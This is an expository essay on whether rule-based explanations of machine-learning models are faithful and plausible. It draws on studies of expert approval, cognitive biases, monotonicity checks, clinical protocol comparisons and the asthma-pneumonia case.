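
One pair consisted of two rules for classifying a mushroom as edible. The short rule required only that the mushroom smell of anise. The long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and a brown spore print. In most pairs, the two rules applied to a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate.

The results are rank correlations (Kendall's τ), which run from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.20 for length means that, when we compare two judgements, the one with the larger difference in length shows the stronger preference for the longer rule about 60% of the time. Bold marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

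| Property of the rule | Traffic | Cities | Films | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | 0.05 | **0.20** | −0.01 | **0.37** |
| Number of conditions, after a quiz on "and" | | −0.03 | | **0.28** |
| Relevance of its most relevant condition | 0.01 | **0.31** | **0.22** | **0.11** |
| Average relevance of its conditions | 0.04 | **0.29** | **0.15** | **−0.19** |
| Prominence of its best-known condition | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.07 | |
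| Confidence, when shown | | | **0.24** | |
| Support, when shown | | | −0.08 | |

People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains, and in two of them they preferred longer ones. The mushroom result is the largest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treats all 250 judgements of those pairs as separate data points, so a few unusual pairs could have strongly affected the result.

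The evidence on rule length is also mixed among experts. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute. But length made little difference to Pazzani's two neurologists.

A preference for longer rules could also make experts more likely to approve redundant conditions, such as the age condition in the hospital's stroke rule.

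### Which biases the data support

The conjunction fallacy is one proposed reason why people might prefer longer rules. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". That answer must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles their mental picture, which is called the representativeness heuristic, and a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda.

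A longer rule might similarly give a fuller picture of a poisonous mushroom, but preferring it is not necessarily a fallacy. Adding a condition to the IF part makes the rule cover the same number of cases or fewer, but its predictions for those cases may be more accurate.

Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test representativeness directly. Their closest evidence is other participants' ratings of how relevant each condition was to the outcome. In three of the four domains, people tended to prefer the rule that contained the most relevant condition. The average relevance of a rule's conditions predicted preference less consistently, and for mushrooms the correlation was negative. One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a rule persuasive. For example, a cardiologist might approve a rule because it mentions an earlier stroke, without thinking much about its other conditions.

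People may also prefer longer rules because they misread "and". In "He invited friends and colleagues", a guest could be either a friend or a colleague. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it makes it apply to fewer. To test this, the researchers added quiz questions in which one of the rules contained conditions that could not both be true. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. This suggests that misreading "and" explains part of the preference, but the harder quiz also excluded more people, and those who remained may have been more careful readers.

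The evidence for insensitivity to sample size is clearer. A rule's confidence is the share of matching cases for which its prediction is correct, and its support is the number of cases it is based on. One rule about films was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and another for 29 of 55 (53%). The first percentage is much more reliable because it comes from far more films. When participants saw these figures, they tended to favour rules with higher confidence, but support had no significant effect. Another group judged the same rules without the figures, and their preferences did not correlate with confidence. Seeing the figures therefore seems to have caused the preference for higher confidence.

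*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) recommends frequencies such as "80 out of 100" to reduce this kind of error. Psychologists have found that frequencies help people reason about probabilities. But the participants in the film experiment saw counts as well as percentages and still largely ignored support, so frequencies may not be enough.

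The data do not support the recognition heuristic, the tendency to assume that a familiar option ranks higher than an unfamiliar one. For example, people often guess that Hong Kong has more inhabitants than Chongqing, although Chongqing has about four times as many. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how well known each condition was from the links to its Wikipedia article, and found no significant correlation with plausibility. Their estimate is only a rough measure of what the participants recognized.

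Kliegr and colleagues discuss twenty biases, some of which could have opposite effects on a rule's appeal. Information bias, the tendency to want more information even when it is irrelevant, could make a rule with an unnecessary condition more attractive. The weak evidence effect could make the same rule less attractive, because adding a weak argument to a strong one sometimes reduces people's belief in the conclusion. Their review mostly applies findings from general psychology to rules, and they call for experiments to test these predictions.

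Two of the biases could be especially important when an expert reviews a long list of rules. People tend to find repeated statements more believable, so a pattern that appears in many overlapping rules may gain credibility each time the expert reads it. Confirmation bias could lead the expert to pick out rules that support an existing belief and overlook rules that contradict it.

### Recent studies with clinicians and other experts

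An expert can find an explanation plausible and still be unwilling to use it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), diagnostic experts rated three kinds of computer-generated argument. They rated arguments based on the features that contributed to a result as the most plausible. Yet in most cases they said they would not use any of the three kinds to explain a decision to a colleague. Comparing Pazzani's ratings of willingness with Fürnkranz's ratings of plausibility is therefore risky.

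Asking experts directly about faithfulness does not necessarily help. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) asked four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, to compare 50 pairs of written explanations. When they rated faithfulness, they could also see the analyses behind the explanations. One specialist rated 45 of the 50 pairs as ties, while another never gave a tie. The majority verdict favoured the same method as an automated judge. But the specialists could at most check whether each explanation matched the analysis behind it, not whether the analysis was faithful to the model.

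A model can also cite medically relevant reasons that have little to do with its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the medical concepts that language models cited when they answered clinical questions. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had driven the answer. The share was highest for anatomical concepts, at 31.8%. These explanations were free text rather than rules, but a doctor who reads them faces the same problem, because a symptom can be relevant to the diagnosis even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

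### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

Suppose a clinic's software runs the dementia list above, but its developer gives the neurologists a different list. This one is from the same study, and FOCL learned it with the constraints:

1. IF over 5 years of education AND fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address THEN normal.
2. ELSE IF over 11 years of education AND fewer than 2 errors saying the months backwards THEN normal.
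3. ELSE IF over 17 years of education THEN normal.
4. ELSE impaired.

A patient with 8 years of education doesn't know the date or the name of a nearby street, and makes four mistakes recalling the address. The printed list classifies this patient as impaired, but the software classifies the patient as normal. The neurologists would probably prefer the printed list to the one the software uses, and they couldn't tell from the sheet that the two differ.

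Measuring fidelity might not raise much suspicion either. Both kinds of list were right for about 91% of patients on average, and two lists with that accuracy must agree on at least about 81% of patients.

The neurologists' verdict depends on the content of the sheet, how the rules are presented, and the neurologists' own knowledge of dementia. If the developer changed the software but not the sheet, the verdict would be the same, even though the sheet might no longer describe the software. So we can't judge from the verdict alone whether the description is faithful.

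Two different models can also produce the same written rule without any deception. For example, "IF mean radius is LOW AND mean concavity is LOW THEN benign" could come from an ordinary ANFIS or from HyperANFIS, which does not check the two conditions separately. Either way, a doctor who agreed with the rule would be agreeing with the same medical claim.

A model's accuracy is not a good reason to think it uses the rules that experts recognize as true, because many different sets of rules can often fit the same data well. Pazzani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which more than 25,000 decision trees were consistent with the same 20 training examples. In their own study, lists that made medical sense were no more accurate, in practice, than lists with many violations.

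Fürnkranz and colleagues give a similar example from French unemployment data. One rule uses latitude and longitude, another uses area and population, and others mix geography with population. They all divide the data in much the same way, into mainland France and the overseas departments. Readers tend to trust a rule more when its conditions are related, so they may prefer some of these rules to others, but that preference would not show which rule a particular model used.

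Approval is evidence of faithfulness only if experts approve faithful rules more often than unfaithful ones. The opposite can happen. Suppose an explanation is equally likely to be an exact printout of a model or a tidied version that doesn't match it. If experts approve 30% of the exact printouts and 80% of the tidied versions, approval lowers the chance that an explanation is exact from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%.

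This could happen whenever a person or software selects explanations because they sound right. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model to propose rules with round, clinically meaningful thresholds, and separately prompts a language model to judge, as a clinical expert, whether a rule is plausible. This doesn't necessarily make the rules unfaithful, because the system builds the scoring model from them. But if a developer used the same filter to choose explanations for an existing model, it could remove accurate descriptions of the model's strangest behaviour.

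In other settings, experts may approve faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones. For instance, if developers have trained a model to respect medical constraints, an accurate explanation of it will probably look more sensible than a random one. But to know how well approval indicates faithfulness in a particular setting, we would need another way to find out which explanations were faithful.

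Kliegr and colleagues want readers' judgements to match how well the data support a rule, and they warn that a person who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it. But even a reader who understood the rule perfectly and had none of the twenty biases would only be better at judging whether the rule was true of patients. They would still have to examine the model to find out whether it used the rule. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) therefore recommends assessing the two properties separately.

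### What approval does establish

Pazzani asked neurologists whether they would follow the lists themselves. A doctor who follows a list carries out the steps printed on it, so the description and the computation are the same. The doctor's approval then shows a willingness to use the rules, which is what matters in practice. Approval is also informative when software makes the decisions, provided someone has checked that it runs the printed list, because the expert is then approving the procedure that will be applied to patients.

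Without such a check, approval shows only that the expert considers the rule consistent with what is known about the subject. Such approval can still be valuable, because a neurologist's knowledge comes from far more patients than the few hundred in the dementia data. The public's preferences between mushroom rules are much weaker evidence about mushrooms, since the researchers deliberately chose topics on which participants could not reliably judge whether a rule was true.

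Even a neurologist who approves a rule probably has better grounds for some parts of it than for others. Medical knowledge strongly supports the claim that people with dementia make more mistakes when recalling an address. It offers much less basis for choosing a threshold of two mistakes over three, or for applying that threshold only to people with more than five years of education.

Experts may also reject lists that predict well. Neurologist 2 rated the unconstrained lists 0.25 out of 10 on average, although lists of that kind classified about nine in ten new patients correctly.

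## Checking rules against prior knowledge

Instead of relying on an expert's reaction to a printed rule, researchers can write down what the field already knows and compare the model with it. The main methods examine different things:

| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Proof that the output never moves the wrong way | The model's output for every possible input |
| Justifiability score | The printed rules or the model's outputs, depending on what counts as a violation |
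| Relative accuracy against a clinical protocol | The model's outputs for the patients in a dataset |
| Filtering by experts | The printed rules |

Rules that agree with medicine one at a time may contradict it once the model combines them.

### Constraints on direction

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which a model's output may move as one input increases. For example, it might require a risk score f to satisfy f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in input j and j is higher in x′. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

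Checking each rule separately is not enough. Consider this rule list:

1. IF age over 70 THEN risk is 20%.
2. ELSE IF earlier stroke THEN risk is 50%.
3. ELSE risk is 5%.

Lines 1 and 2 both give a higher risk than the default, as a doctor would expect. But when a patient with an earlier stroke turns 71, the predicted risk falls from 50% to 20%.

The seven-line stroke list from Letham and colleagues contains a tiny violation of the same kind. Line 5 gives a 65-year-old whose only listed condition is an altered state of consciousness a stroke risk of 16.0%. If the patient also has a narrowed carotid artery, line 4 applies first and the risk drops to 15.8%. The difference is medically unimportant, but nobody would find it by reading either line alone.

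In a neuro-fuzzy model, the averaging can reverse a direction that all the rules share, as in rule base A for the blood pressure drug. If a developer required every rule to show pressure falling as the dose rises, rule base A would fail, even though the model meets the requirement at every dose.

A rule-by-rule check does work for models that simply add up their parts. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) proves this for models of the form

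f(x) = β₀ + Σ gₘ(x).

If no part gₘ falls when an input rises, the sum cannot fall either. The study's model predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, and stronger shaking should never lower its score. A counterexample would be two sites that differ only in the strength of shaking, where the more strongly shaken site gets the lower score. A solver took 480 seconds to search the whole model at once for a counterexample, but less than a second to search one tree. None of the 100 trees contained a counterexample, so the full model has none either.

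The same reasoning applies to any model that adds its rules' scores, but not to a TSK average, whose weights change with the input. If one tree had failed, that would not have shown that the whole model failed, because the other trees might have compensated for it.

Neural networks have no such parts. Developers can penalize violations of a constraint during training, but *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a penalty alone does not guarantee that later predictions will obey it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) adds a guarantee by increasing the penalty until a solver can verify the constraint over the whole input domain. This verification can be slow. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that it is as hard as proving that small changes to an input cannot change the output, a problem for which no method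 is known to be fast in every case. Developers can avoid this step by choosing a design that cannot violate the constraint, such as one with no negative weights on the relevant inputs, but such designs limit what the network can learn.

A constraint proved for a model is a fact about its computation. If a proof establishes that the model's risk never falls when the number of earlier strokes rises, then that statement is faithful to the model, whether or not a cardiologist agrees with it. But it describes only the outputs, so it could not show whether the software runs rule base A or rule base B.

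### Scoring violations

Many models respect some constraints and break others, so a score can be more informative than a pass or fail. Martens and colleagues introduced a measure of justifiability in *Performance of classification models from a user perspective* (2011). A simple score of this kind is

J = Σ wᵢ · (1 − vᵢ / nᵢ).

The sum covers every input with an expected direction. For input i, nᵢ is the number of comparisons in which only that input changes, and vᵢ is the number of those in which the output moves the wrong way. Each weight wᵢ is the importance of that input's constraint, and the weights add up to 1.

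The three-line list above distinguishes four kinds of patient:

| | No earlier stroke | Earlier stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Age 70 or under | 5% | 50% |
| Age over 70 | 20% | 20% |

Age has two comparisons, one in each column, and the second goes against the expected direction. Stroke also has two, one in each row, and neither shows a decrease. With equal weights, J = 0.5 × (1 − 1/2) + 0.5 × (1 − 0/2) = 0.75.

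This calculation covers the whole function because the table includes every possible patient. If the scorer instead checked only whether each printed line gives a higher risk than the default, the list would score a perfect 1. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

The score also doesn't reflect the size of a violation or how many patients it affects. A fall from 16.0% to 15.8% counts as much as a fall from 50% to 20%. And the score depends on weights that somebody has to choose. If the stroke constraint gets twice the weight of the age constraint, the same list scores 0.83.

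### Comparing a model with a clinical protocol

Protocols contain more specific knowledge than constraints on direction. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, used two rules based on public health guidelines for diabetes:

- IF body mass index is at least 30 AND blood glucose is at least 126 THEN diabetes.
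- IF body mass index is at most 25 AND blood glucose is at most 100 THEN healthy.

The rules do not cover anyone else. The data came from 768 women of the Pima people, who have a high rate of diabetes. The researchers trained one neural network on the data alone and another in which each patient whom the protocol classifies correctly counted 2.5 times as much as the others.

Their first measure, relative accuracy, is the share of the protocol's correct answers that the model also gets right:

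RA = (patients whom both classify correctly) / (patients whom the protocol classifies correctly).

The two networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy, 76.2% and 76.5%, but relative accuracy rose from 90.3% to 96.5% with the extra weight. The whole improvement came from women with diabetes, because neither network misclassified any healthy woman whom the protocol had classified correctly. A hospital that wants to replace a protocol has good reason to care about relative accuracy, because the protocol would have avoided every error that lowers it.

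Relative accuracy measures a model's outputs, and only for patients in the dataset whom the protocol classifies correctly. A program that copied the protocol's answers and guessed at random for everyone else would score 100%. The higher score also partly reflects what the networks were trained to do, although Sirocchi and colleagues measured it on patients the networks had not seen.

Their second measure compares reasons. It divides each input into intervals at the thresholds that appear in any of the rules, then records which intervals each rule allows. Suppose the thresholds are those of the protocol, and a network's rule is "IF glucose is at least 126 THEN diabetes":

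| | BMI: low, middle, high | Glucose: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol's diabetes rule | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Network's rule | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The rules agree in four of the six positions, so their similarity is 0.67. The researchers averaged these similarity scores over the patients for whom the protocol gives an answer. The network trained with extra weight was closer to the protocol, even when the researchers included only patients whom the protocol and both networks classified correctly.

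However, a neural network has no printed rules to compare with the protocol, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree with 2 to 12 rules to each network's outputs and compared the tree with the protocol instead. The trees agreed with the networks on at least 85% of patients, but this agreement does not show that the networks use the same conditions as the trees. The measure therefore compares the protocol's rules with rules that approximate the network.

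### Letting experts choose the rules

Expert filtering uses knowledge that nobody has written down as a protocol. In *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*, Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues (2023) studied 266 patients who had come to hospital after fainting. Within 30 days, 45 of them had a serious event such as a dangerous heart rhythm. A search of the data produced candidate rules, each with up to three conditions, that raised or lowered the predicted risk. Two physicians, both among the paper's authors, removed rules that were hard to interpret clinically, kept 20, and graded their effects as low, medium or high.

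These rules adjust the output of XGBoost, a program that builds boosted trees. Adding them raised the model's score for ranking patients by risk from 0.73 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the researchers had searched the entire dataset for rules, including the patients later used for testing, so a rule could do well by matching a coincidence among those patients. The comparison also does not show what the physicians contributed, because it includes no version with 20 rules chosen by a computer.

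In this case, the software runs the printed rules that the physicians examined. A rule such as "raise the predicted risk" faithfully describes one adjustment, though other rules may cancel that adjustment out. The rules do not describe the boosted trees that produce the starting value. The physicians' approval therefore covers only the second stage of the calculation, and the boosted trees in the first stage remain opaque.

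### When agreement becomes the definition

In *Interpretable Clinical Decision-Making Application for Etiological Diagnosis of Ventricular Tachycardia*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost to find the cause of a dangerous fast heart rhythm in 1,305 patients. They built a set of rules from guidelines, expert consensus and the literature to compare the model with medical knowledge. They equate interpretability with how well the explanations agree with expert knowledge.

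This definition combines two questions that need separate answers. By this standard, an accurate printout of the toy hospital's Monday rule would count as uninterpretable, while an explanation that merely repeated the guidelines, whatever the model computed, would rate very highly. Ten cardiologists and five specialists in medical informatics also rated the explanations on qualities such as visual clarity, but none of these ratings measured whether an explanation matched the model.

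The study found broad agreement on trends and some disagreement on thresholds. For example, the model gave a lower probability of ischaemic disease, which comes from poor blood supply to the heart, when the heart's main chamber pumped out around 60% of its blood with each beat. According to the paper, experts expected a lower probability when the share was below 55%. Read literally, that is the opposite trend, but it may be a misprint, since the study's ischaemic patients had the lowest average share, at 49.9%.

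Wang and colleagues also retrained the model without its most important features, and its performance changed only slightly. So, as with the dementia lists, good performance does not show that a model uses the features experts would choose.

### Reading out the knowledge that was put in

Researchers can also build prior knowledge into a neural network before training and extract rules from it afterwards. Three studies from education show why agreement between the extracted rules and the original knowledge is hard to interpret, even though it may look like confirmation.

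In *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge*, Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023) predicted the scores of 427 players in a game that teaches computational thinking. Players guide a mouse through a maze to collect cheese. The researchers started with three rules: a good score depends on concepts and skills; concepts depend on using conditionals and loops; and skills depend on debugging, simulation and using functions.

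Their method, KBANN, turns each rule into part of the network. The rule's conclusion becomes a node, and its conditions become links to that node with high starting weights. KBANN then adds other nodes and links with weights near zero, and training adjusts all the weights. After training, the "skills" node still had its largest weights on debugging (2.63), simulation (2.34) and functions (1.08). The researchers concluded that the network had preserved the causal relationships they gave it, while ordinary networks relied on the number of small pieces of cheese, which players can collect by luck.

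But the designers had named the "skills" node and given it strong links to those three inputs. Finding the links after training shows mainly that training did not remove them. The rest of the extracted formula is more informative. It predicts a high score when

0.83 × concepts + 2.00 × skills + 1.77 × head 1 + 2.42 × (head 2 + head 3) > 4.64.

The three "heads" are extra nodes that are not in the original rules. If each node's value is between 0 and 1, concepts and skills contribute at most 2.83, which is not enough for a high score. Heads 2 and 3 alone can contribute 4.84. In all three heads, the number of big pieces of cheese has the largest weight.

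Small pieces also affect the "skills" node, which has a threshold of 8.5. Each piece has a weight of 0.21, so if the network received the raw counts, an average player's 63 small pieces would contribute about 13. A player could then count as skilled without debugging, simulating or using a function. The node's name would describe what the researchers intended it to represent rather than what it responds to, and would mislead a teacher who approved "IF skills are good THEN the score is high".

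The gain in accuracy, from 83.5% to 84.7%, corresponds to one more correct prediction in a test set of 85 players. Hooshyar and colleagues explained the ordinary networks with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs, but explained the KBANN network by extracting rules from its weights. Some of the difference between the explanations may therefore come from the methods that produced them.

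Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, used KBANN to predict how 453 Estonian pupils would do in a mathematics test four years later. The injected rules grouped the inputs under motivation, cognition, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and learnt knowledge. The network identified 68% of the pupils in the weakest quarter for factual mathematics, while the best of six other methods identified 48%. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing 25 such pupils, of whom the network would have identified 17 and the other method 12.

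The researchers also favour the network because it relies on a more integrated set of factors than the other methods. However, it had a node for metacognition because they had put one there. Training could change only the importance of the nodes, and this was unstable. When the researchers divided pupils at the average mark, learnt knowledge was the most important of the four groups and cognition the least. When they separated the weakest quarter from the rest, using the same pupils, inputs and test, cognition came first. An educational theorist who wanted to learn from the extracted weights would get a different answer depending on where the researchers had divided the pupils.

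Neither study compared its network with an identical one without the rules. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did. Its network predicts whether a pupil will answer the next mathematics question correctly. One added rule treats two correct answers in a row as evidence of mastery, and another treats three wrong answers as evidence against it. With all the training data and full answer histories, the network scored 0.89 with the rules and 0.78 without them, where 0.5 is chance. This is much stronger evidence that the rules improved predictions.

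It is less clear which addition was responsible for the gain. The rule set also includes a component that averages a pupil's earlier answers on the same topic, and removing the rules may have removed this too. The averaging component was the most active of the three, appearing 284 times in the analysed cases, compared with 49 for the rule about wrong answers. Much of the gain could therefore come from averaging earlier answers, and little from the teachers' notion of mastery.

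The network also learns how strongly to apply each rule. The table of rule influence averages absolute values, so it does not show whether a rule raised or lowered predictions. Training could have reversed a rule's effect without changing its name. The rules also do not guarantee sensible behaviour. With the rules and full histories, predictions moved in the opposite direction to the pupil's answer 36% of the time, compared with 44% without the rules.

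### Comparisons that would separate learning from design

Designers can reasonably build prior knowledge into a model. If the software runs the injected rule, they have good grounds for calling a printout of that rule faithful. But the rule's agreement with prior knowledge is not independent evidence that the data support it or that it has much influence on the output.

A useful comparison would be to train the network again with deliberately wrong knowledge, moving debugging and simulation to "concepts" and loops and conditionals to "skills". If the extracted rules matched the wrong grouping just as closely, the original agreement would be weak evidence about the data. Pazzani and colleagues did something similar when they reversed their medical constraints and found that accuracy fell only slightly.

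Researchers could also give every link the same small starting weight and see whether the expected groups emerge. The nodes in such a network have no names, so people who had not seen the theory would need to label them from their weights. If they independently labelled one "skills", that would be much better evidence than a label the designers had assigned. For the network that tracks pupils' answers, the obvious test is to remove the averaging component and the mastery rules separately.

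### Correct rules that look wrong

All these checks can reject a rule that is correct but surprising. Higher blood pressure generally means a higher risk of stroke, so a developer might require predicted risk never to fall as pressure rises. The same constraint would be harmful for patients who have fainted. In the study by Dipaola and colleagues, a systolic pressure above 90 was among the factors that lowered the predicted risk, because very low pressure can be a sign of danger. The physicians also kept rules in which having had no other fainting episode in the past year contributed to a higher risk. A reviewer who expected repeated fainting to be worse might have deleted them.

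Comparing explanations with a protocol has a similar drawback. Sirocchi and colleagues note that rules will probably score lower if they use variables that the protocol leaves out. Their diabetes protocol does not mention family history, although the dataset includes a measure of it. A network that learned to use family history correctly would match the protocol less closely for that reason alone.

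The effect of rejecting a rule also depends on where developers remove it. If they remove it from the model, they may lose a real medical pattern, but the printout can still match the software. If they remove it only from the printout, the software still applies a rule that nobody can see. It would be safer to leave the rule in the printout, mark it as disputed, and use the experts' disagreement to decide which patterns to check against new data.

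## Finding spurious correlations by reading rules

When an expert objects to a rule, the problem may be in the data. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Measuring accuracy is a poor way to find one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well. A reader with outside knowledge may still notice the problem by reading the model's rules.

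### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. One model came from a rule learner that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The learner produced short rules such as "IF systolic blood pressure is below 60 THEN high risk".

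A rule-learning system produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and reach care sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was right about patients in hospital, but using it to decide to send someone with asthma home would have been dangerous.

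The project also had a neural network, which on one dataset ranked patients by risk much better than logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs. The network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers still decided against using the network on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that they knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from it, but could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could remove it by changing one weight.

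The asthma rule was useful because it revealed a pattern in the data, and it didn't have to explain any prediction faithfully to do that. The rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested had between 90 and 427 rules and settled conflicts by a weighted vote, so other rules could outvote one about asthma. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural network had certainly found it too, but they don't report testing the network for it.

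The rules also left out some patterns. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the same data. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

with a separate curve for each of 46 inputs and a coloured map for each of ten pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at all 56 terms. Asthma again lowered the risk, and so did chronic lung disease, heart disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also get faster and more intensive care. According to Caruana, the original rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the doctors in the 1990s had nothing to object to.

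### Repairing the asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term from the finished model or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) deletes the term from a similar model and calls this a conservative edit, since one could argue that patients with asthma should get a higher risk than average. Deleting the term also does not make such a model ignore asthma completely, because another input in the pneumonia data counts how many diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma.

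Caruana warns that removing the asthma variable would not solve the problem. When developers retrain a model without an input, the terms for correlated inputs change. The term for wheezing, which is also in the data, might then include part of asthma's effect, where a reader could easily miss it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes adding an input instead. If the data recorded how intensively doctors had treated each patient, a retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

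*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues against editing the model at all. The model predicts who will die under the usual care, but the doctors wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. Changing the terms that look wrong does not make the model predict that.

This criticism is convincing, and the project's own papers support it. The data covered only hospitalized patients, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and explained that a trial that sent patients home at random would be unethical. The asthma rule is a counterexample. Other terms may depend just as much on hospital treatment without looking odd, and an editor who removes only the terms that look odd would leave them in place.

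Whether the asthma rule is an error also depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs under the usual care should keep the rule.

### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

The doctors in Pittsburgh found one strange rule by chance. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, turned this kind of discovery into a procedure. They set out to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 17 inputs such as age, heart rate and blood tests. Their data came from 24,508 cases at a Boston hospital, collected between 2001 and 2008.

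Their rules came from a method called RuleFit, which works in three steps:

1. Train a boosted ensemble of small decision trees.
2. Turn each path through a tree into a rule.
3. Fit a model that adds up the rules, with a penalty that sets most of their coefficients to zero.

The result has the form

log-odds of death = c₀ + Σ cₖrₖ,

where rₖ is 1 if the patient meets every condition of rule k and 0 otherwise. Of about 2,000 candidate rules, 126 kept a coefficient other than zero.

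Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then saw the IF part of each rule, one at a time and in random order. The screen described the patients who matched the rule and, for comparison, all the patients. The clinicians rated how matching the rule would change a patient's risk of death, from 1 ("highly decrease") to 5 ("highly increase"). They did not see how many of the matching patients had died. They spent 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule.

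A doctor who sees only "asthma" and has to complete the rule will probably answer "higher risk", which reveals the conflict with the data. If the doctor is instead asked to approve the finished rule, "IF asthma THEN lower risk", they may think of a reason why it could be true.

Gennatas and colleagues ranked the 126 rules twice from lowest to highest risk, once by the share of matching patients who had died and once by the clinicians' average rating. The difference measures their disagreement:

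ΔRank = rank in the data − rank given by the clinicians.

For example, if a rule is 30th in the data and 79th according to the clinicians, its ΔRank is −49. A negative number means that the clinicians expected a higher risk than the data show. (One passage in the paper reverses the subtraction, but the published list of disputed rules follows this version.)

The formula uses the death rate of the patients who match a rule, but not the rule's coefficient cₖ, which can be negative even when those patients die more often than average. Suppose one rule adds 1.0 to the log-odds of everyone over 70, which is too much for those with healthy kidneys. A second rule, "over 70 with healthy kidneys", might correct this by subtracting 0.4. If these patients still die more often than average, clinicians who rate them as high risk agree with the data, and ΔRank could be zero, even though the second rule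 lowers the model's prediction. The procedure therefore compares the clinicians' beliefs with the data, and even perfect agreement would not show that they understood what a rule does in the model.

### What the disputed rules revealed

The clinicians were mostly right. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ranking, the death rate rose from each group to the next. They then examined the twelve rules with the most extreme disagreement, six in each direction:

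| Rules | Clinicians' estimate of the risk | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Three with a reduced coma score and no very fast heart rate | Too high | Clinicians expected more risk than the data support |
| Two about old patients in otherwise fair condition | Too high | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| One with a very low coma score | Too high | The data contain miscoded scores |
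| Four with high urea or bilirubin in the blood | Too low | Clinicians underestimated a known danger |
| Two with a high oxygen ratio | Too low | The ratio stood in for something else |

The coma score measures how well a patient responds, and a very low score normally means that the patient is gravely ill. But staff cannot assess patients who are intubated (have a breathing tube), and the database recorded the lowest score for all of them. Gennatas and colleagues confirmed this with the team that maintains the database. Using a later version of the data, which let them identify intubated patients, they found that 28% of 1,236 patients with low scores and no tube died, compared with 19% of 6,493 intubated patients. Rules about very low scores therefore mostly described intubated patients, while the clinicians were presumably thinking of people in a coma. The same error may have affected the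 first three rules in the table, since they also cover patients with low scores.

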